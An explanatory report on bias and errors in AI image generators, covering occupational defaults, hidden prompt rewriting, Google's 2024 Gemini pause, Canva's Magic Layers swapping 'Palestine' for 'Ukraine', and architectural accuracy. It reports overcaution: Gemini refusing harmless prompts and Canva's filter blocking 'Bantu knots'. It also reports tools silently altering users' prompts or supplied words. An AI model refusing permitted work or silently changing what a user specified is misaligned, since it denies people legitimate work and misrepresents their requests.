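In 2023, teams led by Federico Bianchi and Sasha Luccioni found stereotypes of sex and race in how Stable Diffusion and similar models pictured occupations. Bloomberg found that year that only 7% of the doctors Stable Diffusion pictured were women, compared with 39% of doctors in the United States, according to Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*.

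Newer models still have strong defaults, but these differ from model to model. In January 2026, Balestrio tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana). Each model produced 400 pictures for each of four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. Software then estimated the sex, age and race of every face.

| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
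|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

With OpenAI's model, replacing "a human being" with "someone" in the prompt changed the people pictured from almost all male to mostly female. Both models showed young adults, with average estimated ages of 32 for OpenAI's and 27 for Google's.

The software classed 96% of all the faces as white, and none of Google's 1,600 as Black or Asian. The skin measurements varied more, and for "an individual" about a quarter of Google's pictures fell in the darker half of a six-step scale. Balestrio suggests that blush and warm makeup on female faces affected the measured color, but the software may also have classed some brown-skinned people as white. The 96% figure may therefore be too high, but the error would have to be very large for the pictures to show a varied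 set of people.

OpenAI published its own figures for an earlier model in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), prompts for one person, such as "a doctor", produced men 79% of the time and white people 67% of the time. The previous model, DALL-E 3, had produced 86% and 90%. OpenAI also generated 20 pictures for each prompt and measured their variety with Shannon entropy. For two sexes, with p as the share of men, the formula is:

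H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 when all the pictures show one sex and 1 when the split is even. If every prompt had produced 79% men, H would have been about 0.74. OpenAI reported 0.27, roughly the value for 19 people of one sex and one of the other. The women must have come mostly from particular prompts, perhaps for jobs that people associate with women. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same sex, so a designer who keeps generating new pictures of a consultant may never see a woman.

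Audits of one model can also contradict each other. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that DALL-E 3's default people tended to be white, young and female, but its 2025 figures show mostly men. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, again found more women than men, including a set of data scientists who were all female. They noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before the model received them. These tests used different prompts, and the hidden changes probably differed too, so each result describes one product on one date with one list of prompts.

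Auditors also need something to compare the pictures with. Bloomberg used the American workforce, while *BAFIS*, a 2026 project that tested image models on occupations with English and German prompts, used German employment statistics. *BAFIS* reports no increase in gender bias relative to those statistics, and less bias with German prompts in most categories. A model can match a labor market and still show few female engineers, because few women work as engineers there. A hospital has to decide for itself whether its brochure should show the staff it has, the staff it hopes to recruit or the patients it serves.

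OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* contain detailed figures on blocked images but none on who appears in the pictures.

### When the prompt names the group

A designer can specify race and sex in the prompt, but other differences remain. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Their main prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight jobs, including doctor, nurse and pharmacist, and none of the prompts mentioned looks.

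For part of the study, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of faces on a scale from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. This fits the finding that several reward models favor attractive faces, although Alvero and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

Attractiveness also varied with the label in the prompt. The top-ranked group differed among three automated scorers, but all three placed Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three. The scorers might be biased, and one of the two main ones was trained only on Asian and white faces rated by people in China, so Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people. On the two main scorers, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standardized units in the photographs, and 0.61 and 0.74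 in the generated pictures. A constant bias toward white faces in the scorers would have produced equal gaps. However, the scores match human ratings only moderately, and they match one another least on Black faces, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

A second experiment suggests that such pictures can affect how people judge real people. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 Americans to assess job applicants. Participants who saw profiles with very attractive generated faces among the others then advanced 72.5% of a fixed set of real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% for participants who had seen only ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers had picked generated faces that averaged 5.75 for attractiveness, so ordinary output might have a smaller effect. Hospitals have reason to wonder whether a brochure full of handsome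 generated doctors makes patients trust the real ones less, but nobody has tested this.

### How a developer changes the mix

OpenAI started to correct DALL-E 2's defaults in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique meant to make images reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

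OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. On the day of the announcement, the data scientist Max Woolf wrote that the updated model followed prompts less accurately than before, and other users agreed. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that they suspected the new diversity technique was the cause.

OpenAI documented using automatic prompt rewriting for the same purpose with DALL-E 3. If a request includes people but doesn't specify their identity, ChatGPT has built-in instructions to describe them in the longer prompt it sends to the image model. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* gives the example of "a group of pedestrians", which can become "a diverse group of pedestrians" with further detail about the scene. This changes only the request, so the image model's own biases remain.

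OpenAI measured how often its prompt rewriting worked as intended. The score was 60.8 with untuned instructions and 64.0 with tuned ones. Using a second model to further rewrite the prompt raised the score to up to 77.1. OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 without this second step because it would have added delay and complexity, so those concerns partly determined which people appeared in a client's brochure.

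The rewriting also caused errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things. A description of one person could also affect how another person looked. In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an Asian or African guitarist. The word "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too, while "African" had no such effect on her. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, carry biases and go against a user's preferences.

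### Google's pause in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people, using the image model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing its images of Black Vikings and Black soldiers in Nazi uniform, as Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts. Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, Google stopped it from generating any pictures of people.

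Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the pause the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

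OpenAI's published condition for DALL-E 2 shows how easily this can happen, though Google may have used a different method. The condition was that the prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender. "A German soldier in 1943" meets it, just as "a firefighter" does. The date and the army narrow down who the soldier could have been, but a rule that checks only for words about race doesn't take them into account. The rule would also have to check that nothing else in the prompt implies the person's race or gender, which takes some knowledge of history.

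The refusals had a separate cause. Google had also tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual pictures and images of real people. Raghavan writes that the model became much more cautious "over time" and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. He doesn't explain what changed during those three weeks, or why the refusals seemed to concern white people in particular. He denies that Google wanted to exclude any group, and says that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

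Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results had "offended our users and shown bias", according to Michigan Public (2024). He promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. That August, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users who wrote in English, according to its *New in Gemini*.

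OpenAI later published a test for the same fault, which measured how often pictures matched requests such as "the founding fathers", where the expected people are clear. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and its successor 97%. Two years after the pause, Google's image model still produced almost only white people in Balestrio's test. However, Balestrio used the programming interface, and the Gemini app may add instructions that the interface doesn't.

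### Correcting the default or leaving it alone

A designer making a page about a hospital's history might ask an image generator for "nurses on our ward in 1925". If the hospital is in a small Norwegian town, a rule that varies ethnicity would produce a staff that never existed. If Black doctors founded the hospital in a segregated American city, the generator's default without that rule would also get the staff wrong, by making the nurses white. Neither hospital chose who appears in its picture, and turning the rule off would help only the Norwegian one.

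The case for correcting the output rests on scale. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 34 million generated images a day. A stock photographer who always cast men as surgeons would affect one catalog, but a model that always shows surgeons as men affects everyone who asks it for one. Most of those users are thinking about the layout or the deadline and won't specify a sex. Without a correction, the captions, filters and ratings determine who appears, and few people would defend the resulting mix if someone proposed it openly.

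One objection to prompt rewriting is that it is hidden from the user. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a user who specifies the people in a brief, receives different ones and spends another round putting them back. The article recommends approving a concept before generating the final picture and reading the rewritten prompt where the tool shows it. It also warns that neither a bad picture nor a chatbot's explanation establishes the cause.

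OpenAI sorted people into seven groups, including "Latino" and "Indian", which make more sense in the United States than in Kenya or Kazakhstan. For its 2025 model, prompts for one person produced 67% white, 19% Black, 2% East Asian and 2% Indian people. More than a third of the world's population lives in India or China, so this mix is much closer to the US population than to the world population, which OpenAI set out to reflect in 2022. OpenAI concedes that its choices may not match the makeup of any specific culture or region, and says it eventually wants defaults that suit the user's location.

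The case for correcting is stronger for open requests, because not correcting is also a choice, and usually a worse one. But that doesn't justify hiding the correction from the designer. If a tool showed the designer the sentence it had added about the two nurses, the designer could delete it or replace it with a description of the people who work on the ward.

### Dove's pledge and what a prompt can do

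In April 2024 Dove, Unilever's soap and skin care brand, pledged never to use AI to represent real women in its advertising, and it published a guide to writing prompts for pictures that show a wider range of women. Few clients state their values about generated people so clearly. Dove's designers also avoid the problem of bias in generated pictures of women, because they use photographs of real women instead. A hospital could do the same by photographing its own staff.

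The guide is for people who use the tools anyway, and it advises them to state in the prompt what a model would otherwise fill in. This often works. Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* found that replacing "a portrait of a doctor" with "a portrait of a female doctor" mostly produced what the prompt specified, but that such additions could also reduce the variety and quality of the pictures. If the designer adds "female" and "Black", the model may return much the same woman every time.

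General requests for diversity are less reliable. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts with ones that encouraged diversity, for five roles and five models, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4. With the diversity prompts, some models produced a better mix, some hardly changed, and others overcorrected until everyone again looked alike. A designer would have to test the wording on the model they are using, and again after an update.

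For the brochure, it would be safer to plan the whole set of pictures before generating any. The hospital could ask for a consultant in her late fifties, a male nurse and a wheelchair user who works in the pharmacy instead of waiting for treatment. This lets the designer control the mix across the pages, which no single prompt can do. It won't remove the differences in attractiveness that Alvero and colleagues found, because those appeared even when the prompt named the group. Asking for ordinary faces may help with some models, but a prompt can't correct a detail that the designer doesn't recognize as wrong.

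### Asking people about pictures of their own culture

Pictures of a culture the designer doesn't know often contain mistakes the designer may not notice. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) mentions the circle made with thumb and forefinger, which means "OK" to Americans but is deeply offensive in Turkey and Brazil. A designer might approve a picture of a smiling doctor making this gesture for a leaflet in Turkish, and counting the sexes and skin colors shown wouldn't reveal the mistake.

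Kiden and colleagues developed a way to find such problems by asking the people concerned. They first reviewed 27 studies and found that researchers most often reduced culture to measurable stand-ins such as nationality, gender or skin tone. Fewer studies looked at food, clothing or festivals, and only a few combined these kinds of evidence. Automated scores could differ from what people saw in the pictures, and human judgments were hard to repeat.

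Kiden and colleagues, an international team based at British universities, then held three online workshops to work out what makes a picture culturally sensitive. One main conclusion was that members of a culture have to evaluate pictures of it themselves. In a trial of this approach, the team started with their own cultures and invited others from the same cultures to check and add to their judgments. Evaluators from eight countries took part in the trial, and the whole project involved 59 people from 19 countries. In one prompt, the team asked Gemini for a birthday party in each of eight countries, including Ireland, Nigeria, Qazaqstan and Uganda.

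The evaluators gave scores and explained them, and they disagreed within communities as well as between them. Kiden and colleagues report this disagreement as a result, whereas a ranking of models would hide it by averaging the scores. Their method also covers where a wrong detail might have come from and whom it could harm.

The project had about three people per country, too few to establish what Nigerians or Koreans in general think of these models. The researchers also say they consider the models too costly, and some think the risks outweigh the benefits. These views may have made them quicker to notice faults. The approach takes a lot of time, and its results go out of date as models and cultures change.

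A developer would find it hard to repeat this for every culture and every new version. The hospital's task is easier because it needs to check only a dozen pictures for one city. A few patients and nurses from the communities it serves could look through a draft in an afternoon. If they disagree about a picture, the designer can ask them why before printing.

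## A Canva tool that changed the words on a poster

In April 2026, users of the online design platform Canva found that its Magic Layers feature had replaced a word they had supplied, whereas the tools in the cases so far filled in choices that the request had left open. Magic Layers, launched a month earlier, turns a flat image into a design whose parts a user can move and edit. PetaPixel's *Canva's New AI-Powered Tool Caught Swapping 'Palestine' for 'Ukraine'* reports that an X user called Rosie (@ros_ie9) ran a poster with the words "cats for Palestine" through the feature and got back "cats for Ukraine".

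### What users found and what Canva did

Other X users got the same result, and the replacement was "Ukraine" each time. The tool left "Gaza" unchanged, and reportedly "Israel" too, according to DIW's *Canva Fixes Design Tool After Reported "Palestine" to "Ukraine" Change, Audit Underway* (2026). The reports don't give the number of people who tried it. People whose posters came out right had little reason to post about it, so the replications don't show how often the swap occurred. The Verge found no change in its own test, but this may show only that the fix worked. Its article, reproduced in techyes' *Canva magic layers ai replacing palestine* (2026), already includes Canva's statement that it had resolved the issue.

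Canva apologized and said it was adding checks. In Gizmodo's *Canva Admits Its AI Tool Removed 'Palestine' From Designs*, the company also said it had launched an audit into the cause and was reviewing its internal testing. Canva called the problem isolated, which could mean it affected one feature, one word or only a few users. DIW asked what had caused the swap and whether another company's AI was involved, but had received no answer when it published its report in late April. Canva doesn't appear to have published the audit's findings or named a cause since.

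The OECD's *Canva AI Tool Replaces 'Palestine' with 'Ukraine' in User Designs, Prompting Apology* lists the event as an AI incident and attributes it to a malfunction. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it adds no evidence about the cause.

### Copying letters and rebuilding text

When a designer exports a poster as a PNG or JPEG file, the letters become pixels. The file no longer records the wording, the typeface or how the objects were layered. Many editable files could produce the same picture, so a program that turns the picture back into an editable file has to guess a plausible one. *ReDesign* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the problem ill-posed.

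Canva has described its method only in general terms. According to the launch announcement, Magic Layers interprets the design as a whole instead of tracing outlines, and "restores text as live boxes". The feature is part of the Canva Design Model, the company's own AI model. A live text box contains editable characters, so at some point the software has to identify which characters the pixels represent.

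Published research systems show how this can work. In *ReDesign*, one program finds and reads the text, a second marks the pixels that belong to the letters, and an image model erases them and fills in the background. Another program then identifies the typeface so that the system can set the text again in a new text box, which contains whatever the first program read. In *CreatiParser*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which takes in a picture and produces text, to write out the characters along with their position, font, size and color. Ordinary software then draws them.

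*LayerD* (Suzuki, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by separating a design into layers of pixels, and leaves text recognition as an optional later step. A word copied this way may have ragged edges, but copying it doesn't require identifying it. The user can move the word or change its color, but can't retype it.

A system that rebuilds text can check its output. After each split, *ReDesign* tests whether the new parts cover the original area and whether they contain anything that wasn't in the original. Such a check would catch the change to "Ukraine" only if it also compared the wording.

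### Did the tool prefer a likelier phrase?

One possible cause is the way vision-language models read. They write an answer piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on both the picture and the words already written. For the last word on the poster, this works roughly as follows:

odds of "Ukraine" over "Palestine" = (fit of the letters to "Ukraine" ÷ fit to "Palestine") × (probability of "Ukraine" after "cats for" ÷ probability of "Palestine")

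Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has made "Ukraine" 20 times as likely as "Palestine" after "cats for". If the lettering is sharp and fits "Palestine" 1,000 times better than "Ukraine", the odds are 1,000 ÷ 20, or 50 to 1 in favor of "Palestine", and the model almost always writes it. If the lettering is small or ornate and fits "Palestine" only five times better, the odds are 20 ÷ 5, or 4 to 1 in favor of "Ukraine".

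Text-reading models do make such substitutions. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, replaced words in printed passages with absurd ones and gave the pages to DeepSeek-OCR. It read "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast". When the pages contained random letters instead of English, its precision at the most compressed setting fell from 88% to 20%. PaddleOCR-v5, which recognizes letters in a separate step from interpreting language, still reached almost 90%. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited a sign to read "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL".

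Models also seldom leave the answer blank when they can't read something. When *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) analyzed unfamiliar writing systems, models answered in the wrong script 68.4% of the time on average and gave no answer 6.0% of the time.

These experiments fit the Canva case only loosely. The words that models misread were mostly nonsense or out of place, and the replacements usually looked similar. "Palestine" is an ordinary word and shares little with "Ukraine" beyond the last three letters. Poster lettering is also usually large. When DeepSeek-OCR used the least compressed of the three settings, the absurd words lowered its precision by only 0.6 percentage points. This explanation also doesn't easily account for "Gaza", because "cats for Gaza" isn't obviously a more common phrase than "cats for Palestine".

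### Did a filter or an instruction change the word?

A content filter may also have caused the change. According to DIW, Canva says that it automatically moderates some prompts on political topics. Canva's (2024) terms for its AI products prohibited users from generating any political content. A filter based on a list of words could affect "Palestine" but not "Gaza" if only the first was on the list. But filters normally block or warn, and one designed to avoid politics would be unlikely to insert the name of another country at war.

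A filter combined with a learned phrase could have caused the swap. If the software blocked "Palestine", the model would use the next most likely ending for "cats for", which might be "Ukraine". Banning the typeface Inter can lead a model to use Space Grotesk in much the same way. There is no public evidence that Canva's software did this.

A faulty built-in instruction could also be responsible. A developer might have told the model to correct place names or avoid disputed ones, or left in an example from testing that contained "for Ukraine". An edited instruction takes effect at once, which would fit Canva's quick repair. But Canva could have stopped a misreading just as quickly by checking the output, and its statement mentions additional checks. The filter or instruction might also have come from another company, since Canva uses other companies' technology for some of its generative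 features, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features*.

A few more posters might have separated these explanations:

| Text on the poster | If the model preferred a likelier phrase | If a filter acted on the word | If an instruction was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats for Palestine" in large, plain letters | Probably unchanged | Changed or blocked | Changed |
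| "Palestine" alone, as on a map | Probably unchanged | Changed or blocked | Depends on the instruction |
| "Cats for" and a country that posters rarely mention | Sometimes changed | Unchanged | Probably unchanged |

Since the fix, outsiders can no longer run these tests, though Canva could if it kept a copy of the old version. The published facts don't settle whether a rule or a learned phrase caused the change. Only one word seems to have been affected, which suggests a rule, but the choice of "Ukraine" suggests a learned phrase.

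Many users suspected political bias, and they had some reason to. Gizmodo notes that a Meta image tool in WhatsApp had produced a picture of a boy with a gun in response to a request for a Palestinian. If the change was accidental, Canva was not censoring anyone, but the altered poster would still promote a different cause from the one its maker had chosen.

### Filters that refuse openly

When a filter refuses a request, the user at least knows it. Black Enterprise describes a Canva user named Parker who typed "Black woman with Bantu knots" and got an error warning that "bantu may result in unsafe or offensive content". Bantu knots are a hairstyle of small coiled buns, and a designer making a price list for a hair salon would need to name them. Other users got the same result with similar wording about race.

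Parker blamed a likely lack of Black women on Canva's AI team. "Bantu" may also have been on a list of slurs, because South Africa's apartheid government used it as an official label for Black people. Both explanations could be true, since a colleague who wore the hairstyle would probably have noticed the problem before customers did.

Canva had reasons to filter strictly. Its 2024 terms asked users not to create anything harmful. That year it also agreed to buy Leonardo.AI, an image-generation startup that critics had faulted over deepfake pornography, according to *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn* (Goldman, 2024). Leonardo claimed that its filters were robust, but a hacker who specializes in getting around such filters told Goldman he didn't believe it. If he is right, someone determined to make a deepfake can get past a strict word list by trying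 other words, and the list mostly stops people like the salon's designer, who types the ordinary name of the hairstyle.

A rule can also exclude professional work even when the filters work correctly. The same 2024 terms prohibited using the AI products for any content about treating, preventing, diagnosing or transmitting disease. Canva presumably wanted to keep its models from giving wrong medical advice, but read literally, the rule also covered a hospital's handwashing poster with text written by its own doctors. Canva may have changed these terms since.

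An open refusal wastes time and can be insulting, as it was when Google's Gemini refused to picture white people in 2024. But the salon's designer can see which word caused the refusal, complain about it and use a photograph instead. Black Enterprise reports that Canva responded once Parker's post drew attention. With Magic Layers, by contrast, a user had to reread the poster to notice a change in wording that should have stayed the same.

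### When the client has already specified the words

Suppose an animal charity has approved the wording "cats for Palestine", and its designer, who has only a flat image of the poster, wants to move the cat to make room for a date. A better prompt can help when a tool picks the wrong color or shows only young doctors, because the designer can state what was missing. But here the image already contained the exact words, and the user only uploaded it and pressed a button. Canva even promoted Magic Layers as a way to avoid repeated prompting, which it said "can unintentionally alter the entire design".

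The designer may also look for the wrong kind of mistake. After a conversion, people expect rough edges, a slightly different typeface or a line out of place, but a rebuilt word can be sharp, in the right position and still wrong. If the designer couldn't read the poster's language, the wrong word would look as good as the right one, and the charity might discover the mistake only after printing.

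The charity could find it hard to recover the cost from Canva. The University of Edinburgh quotes a disclaimer in which Canva gives "no warranty or guarantee as to the accuracy, completeness or reliability" of what its generative tools produce. The university therefore advises people to check all AI output. The designer can compare the output with the input, or paste every line again from the text the charity approved. Keeping the original editable file avoids the need for conversion.

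Canva introduced an "AI off" switch in November 2026, according to *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch* (Foley, 2026). The switch does little for a designer who needs AI to separate the layers without changing the words.

Canva could build that distinction into Magic Layers by keeping the original letters as a movable picture until someone clicks to edit them. Only then would the tool show the text it has recognized beside the original for approval. A misreading, a filter or a bad instruction could then affect only a line the user was already looking at. The designer would need one extra click for each piece of text, but could move the cat without risking a change to the word "Palestine".

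## Buildings and local building traditions

An architect who asks an image generator for an unbuilt house has no original to compare the picture with, whereas the animal charity could check its poster against the wording it had approved. The picture also leaves out most of the house, because it shows only one side, usually from the street.

Architects mostly use image generators at the start of a project. They describe the site, materials and mood, or upload a rough sketch, and soon have several realistic views to discard, vary or show to the client. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Transform Sketches into Realistic Visualizations of Iconic Buildings* (Atalay, 2026) describes the sketch phase as a time when the requirements are still partly open but the decisions about the building largely become clear. A quick picture made then may therefore influence the building more than a careful drawing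 made six months later.

An ordinary image generator produces only a picture of a building, so the walls have no thickness and a staircase behind a window may lead nowhere. The same facade could fit many floor plans, just as the same poster could come from many editable files. A generated floor plan is also only a picture. In *Evaluating daylight performance of AI-generated housing plans*, Çelik (2025) generated plans with ChatGPT, Copilot and LookX, then redrew them in drafting software before simulating their daylight in five climate zones.

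Other AI tools do produce a building model. *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (Horvath, 2026) describes a plug-in in which four language-model agents plan, program and check an editable model with rooms and walls. The plug-in's developers report that the results followed the rules almost 99% of the time, although complex layouts still caused problems.

### Doric columns with Corinthian leaves

In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) tested image generators on well-documented architecture, most of it European or American. They used 20 prompts for a building in a named style, such as Byzantine or Art Deco, and ten for an element, such as a mansard roof. In January 2025, Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney each produced four pictures per prompt, for a total of 600, including four that failed. Two architectural historians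 on the team scored every picture as accurate or inaccurate against written criteria and settled disagreements by discussion.

On average, 42% of the pictures were accurate. Imagen 3 did best with 52% and Microsoft's tool did worst with 32%, although the differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant. Common styles and elements averaged 2.05 accurate pictures out of four, while rare ones averaged 0.76.

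Most sets of four pictures were either all accurate (31%) or all inaccurate (42%). If each picture had an independent 42% chance of being accurate, only 3% of sets would be all accurate and 11% all inaccurate. The observed figures also imply that about seven in ten inaccurate pictures came from sets with no accurate picture. An architect who gets an inaccurate Carolingian church will therefore probably get another by repeating the request. Magrill and colleagues suggest that a model produces a familiar prototype when its training data contains few examples of a style. They didn't examine that data, so this is a hypothesis.

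The clearest error was in capitals, the tops of columns. A Doric capital is a plain round cushion under a square slab, an Ionic one has scrolls, and a Corinthian one is covered in carved leaves. The historians accepted 19 of 20 Corinthian capitals but only 2 of 40 Doric and Ionic ones, and about 60% of the Doric and Ionic pictures looked Corinthian. The high Corinthian score may therefore reflect little knowledge of the three types, since a tool that decorates every capital would also do well on Corinthian prompts.

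The tools also confused medieval Gothic with its nineteenth-century revival. They added floors to modernist buildings that resembled Le Corbusier's two-story Villa Savoye. With Byzantine buildings, they sometimes got the surface decoration right but had trouble arranging the main volumes as a Byzantine plan requires. A client might like such a picture without noticing that the building has the wrong shape.

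The scoring criteria also misdate Carolingian architecture to the early fourth century, when it belongs to the time of Charlemagne, around 800. Carolingian was among the prompts with low scores, so some accurate pictures may have lost points. The tools tested are almost two years old, and newer ones may do better.

### Vernacular houses and pigeon towers

Vernacular architecture is what local people build from the materials at hand, usually without an architect, and adapt over generations to their climate and customs. Horvath summarizes a 2026 study by Çelik that tested several generators, including DALL-E 3 and Leonardo.ai, on vernacular housing in Turkey, Japan and Mexico. Çelik used standardized prompts and had experts assess the form, materials, roof, openings, symmetry and spatial organization of the results. Çelik combined their judgments using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which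 people compare criteria two at a time to decide how much each should count.

Leonardo.ai came closest to the real traditions, followed by DALL-E 3. The tools reproduced the main forms and materials reasonably well but consistently simplified the spatial and cultural logic. In a traditional Japanese house, for example, sliding screens let a family divide a large room or open it up. A picture can show the screens without showing how the family uses them. Most of Çelik's criteria concern features visible from outside, so a tool could rank first without producing a functional house.

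*From Clay to Code* (Pishahang and Badiei, 2026) examines how AI image generators depict Iranian pigeon towers, whose appearance follows directly from their use. The towers are round mudbrick structures with thousands of nesting cells, where farmers collected droppings for fertilizer. The holes let in birds, air and light, and the thick walls keep the temperature stable. Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and a version of Stable Diffusion mostly got the cylinder and the rows of holes right. When a prompt asked for better airflow to dry the manure, DALL-E 3 produced little more than a neater copy of the old tower. A reference photograph improved the proportions but made the images less varied.

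Pishahang and Badiei conclude that the models misread the climatic reasoning behind the towers, but their evidence is weak. They judged the pictures themselves, and their comments under "Context & Environment" mostly concern scenery, such as "realistic desert palette". A photorealistic image can't show whether air would move through a tower. Testing that would require a model of the interior, which the generators didn't provide.

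### Houses and streets by country

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared 160,000 pictures from four open image models. Each prompt named one of 16 countries and one of ten subjects, including a house and a shopfront. A vision-language model answered questions about every picture.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed stone in 99% of its images of Egyptian houses and brick in 88% of its images of British houses. The researchers measure variety as an effective number of options, exp(H), where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares, calculated with natural logarithms. If the remaining houses in each group all had the same second material, the effective number of materials would be 1.06 for Egypt and 1.44 for Britain. Stone is a poor default for Egypt, where villagers traditionally built with mudbrick and newer houses usually have concrete frames filled with red brick. However, the vision-language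 model used to identify the materials may have mistaken some mudbrick for stone, as it matched human answers on only 87% of questions about the main subject.

The same model rated how wealthy each picture looked, from 1 to 5. India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Average incomes in these countries differ, and the ratings also cover subjects such as dogs and cooking pots. The narrow range within each country is a bigger problem for an architect, who may get shabby surroundings from one model when designing an ordinary apartment block in Lagos. FLUX.1 could make everything spotless, since its subjects averaged 4.73 out of 5 for physical condition across all the countries.

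*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models on six countries and found that when a prompt named no country, the pictures most closely resembled American ones. Houses and landmarks tended to look modern when the prompt named the United States or no country, but traditional for most of the other countries. An architect who asks for "a house in Kenya" may therefore get a traditional house rather than a modern one.

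Asking the tool to correct a picture can make it worse. In the same study, the researchers told editing models five times in a row to make a picture represent a given country. An automatic score for how well the picture matched the prompt stayed level or rose, while ratings by people from that country fell sharply. Those ratings average image quality and cultural accuracy, so damage from repeated editing may explain part of the fall, but a separate measure of cultural accuracy also fell.

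Naming a smaller place in the prompt may help. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2025), in *AI's Blind Spots*, generated 150 street views for each American state, each state capital and the prompt "USA". Pictures of nearby states were often similar, so the two models tested had learned some geography. Given only "USA", they mostly produced big-city streets and underrepresented deserts, small towns and tropical places.

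Newer models differ widely. Janda (2025), in *North Bohemia as a Low-Resource Visual Context*, tested four of them on everyday places in a Czech industrial region, such as a housing estate, a bus stop and a row of garages. The prompts asked for an ordinary documentary style, and most were set in the 1990s. Janda checked 26 pictures per model for eight kinds of distortion, including missing local signs, tidied-up streets and postcard prettiness, and scored each kind from 0 to 2, so a picture could score at most 16.

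| Model | Average distortion (0 to 16) | Buildings from the wrong region (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v7 | 7.50 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 3.85 | 0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.38 | 0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.38 | 0 |

Three of the four models never gave the region another place's architecture. Nano Banana Pro even put readable Czech signs on a village grocery and pub. Midjourney's largest fault was its arty style, which an architect could discount more easily than a wrong roof. Janda did the scoring alone, and a second person might have scored the images differently. Even so, the gap between Midjourney and the other models is large enough to suggest that a weak result for one region may reflect the choice of tool as much as the region's obscurity.

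### Photographs without plans

The training data probably explains much of this. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led *GeoDiv*, used a language model to find place names in English captions from three large image collections. The captions covered 20 subjects, including houses, kitchens and roads. Of the captions that indicated a country, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. South America's share was 26.4% in Spanish captions, so a developer who collects mainly English captions will miss many pictures of South American houses.

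Captions for interiors also often omit the location. In the largest English collection, 83% of captions for kitchens and 85% for living rooms gave no location, compared with 37% for houses. A model trained on these captions has less chance to learn how a Turkish kitchen differs from a Canadian one.

More pictures don't guarantee more variety, because people publish some views far more than others. Norway appeared more often than Mexico in the same collection, but its pictures were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenery and bridges. An early Stable Diffusion model trained on this kind of data produced pictures that were realistic but showed very little of the variety in real photographs. The researchers didn't retrain it on a different mix, so they haven't shown that the captions caused this. They also say it is unclear whether their findings apply to models trained on private data.

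The idea that captions rarely describe floor plans or daily use is also an inference, though a reasonable one. People usually photograph a house to sell it, rent it out or remember a visit, and they are more likely to write "traditional house in Yazd" than to explain which door guests use. Horvath, drawing on the writer Kate Crawford, notes that a concrete noun such as "apple" is easier to match to a picture than an abstract one such as "health". Privacy is closer to health. Anyone with access to the public caption collections could check the inference by counting how often such words appear.

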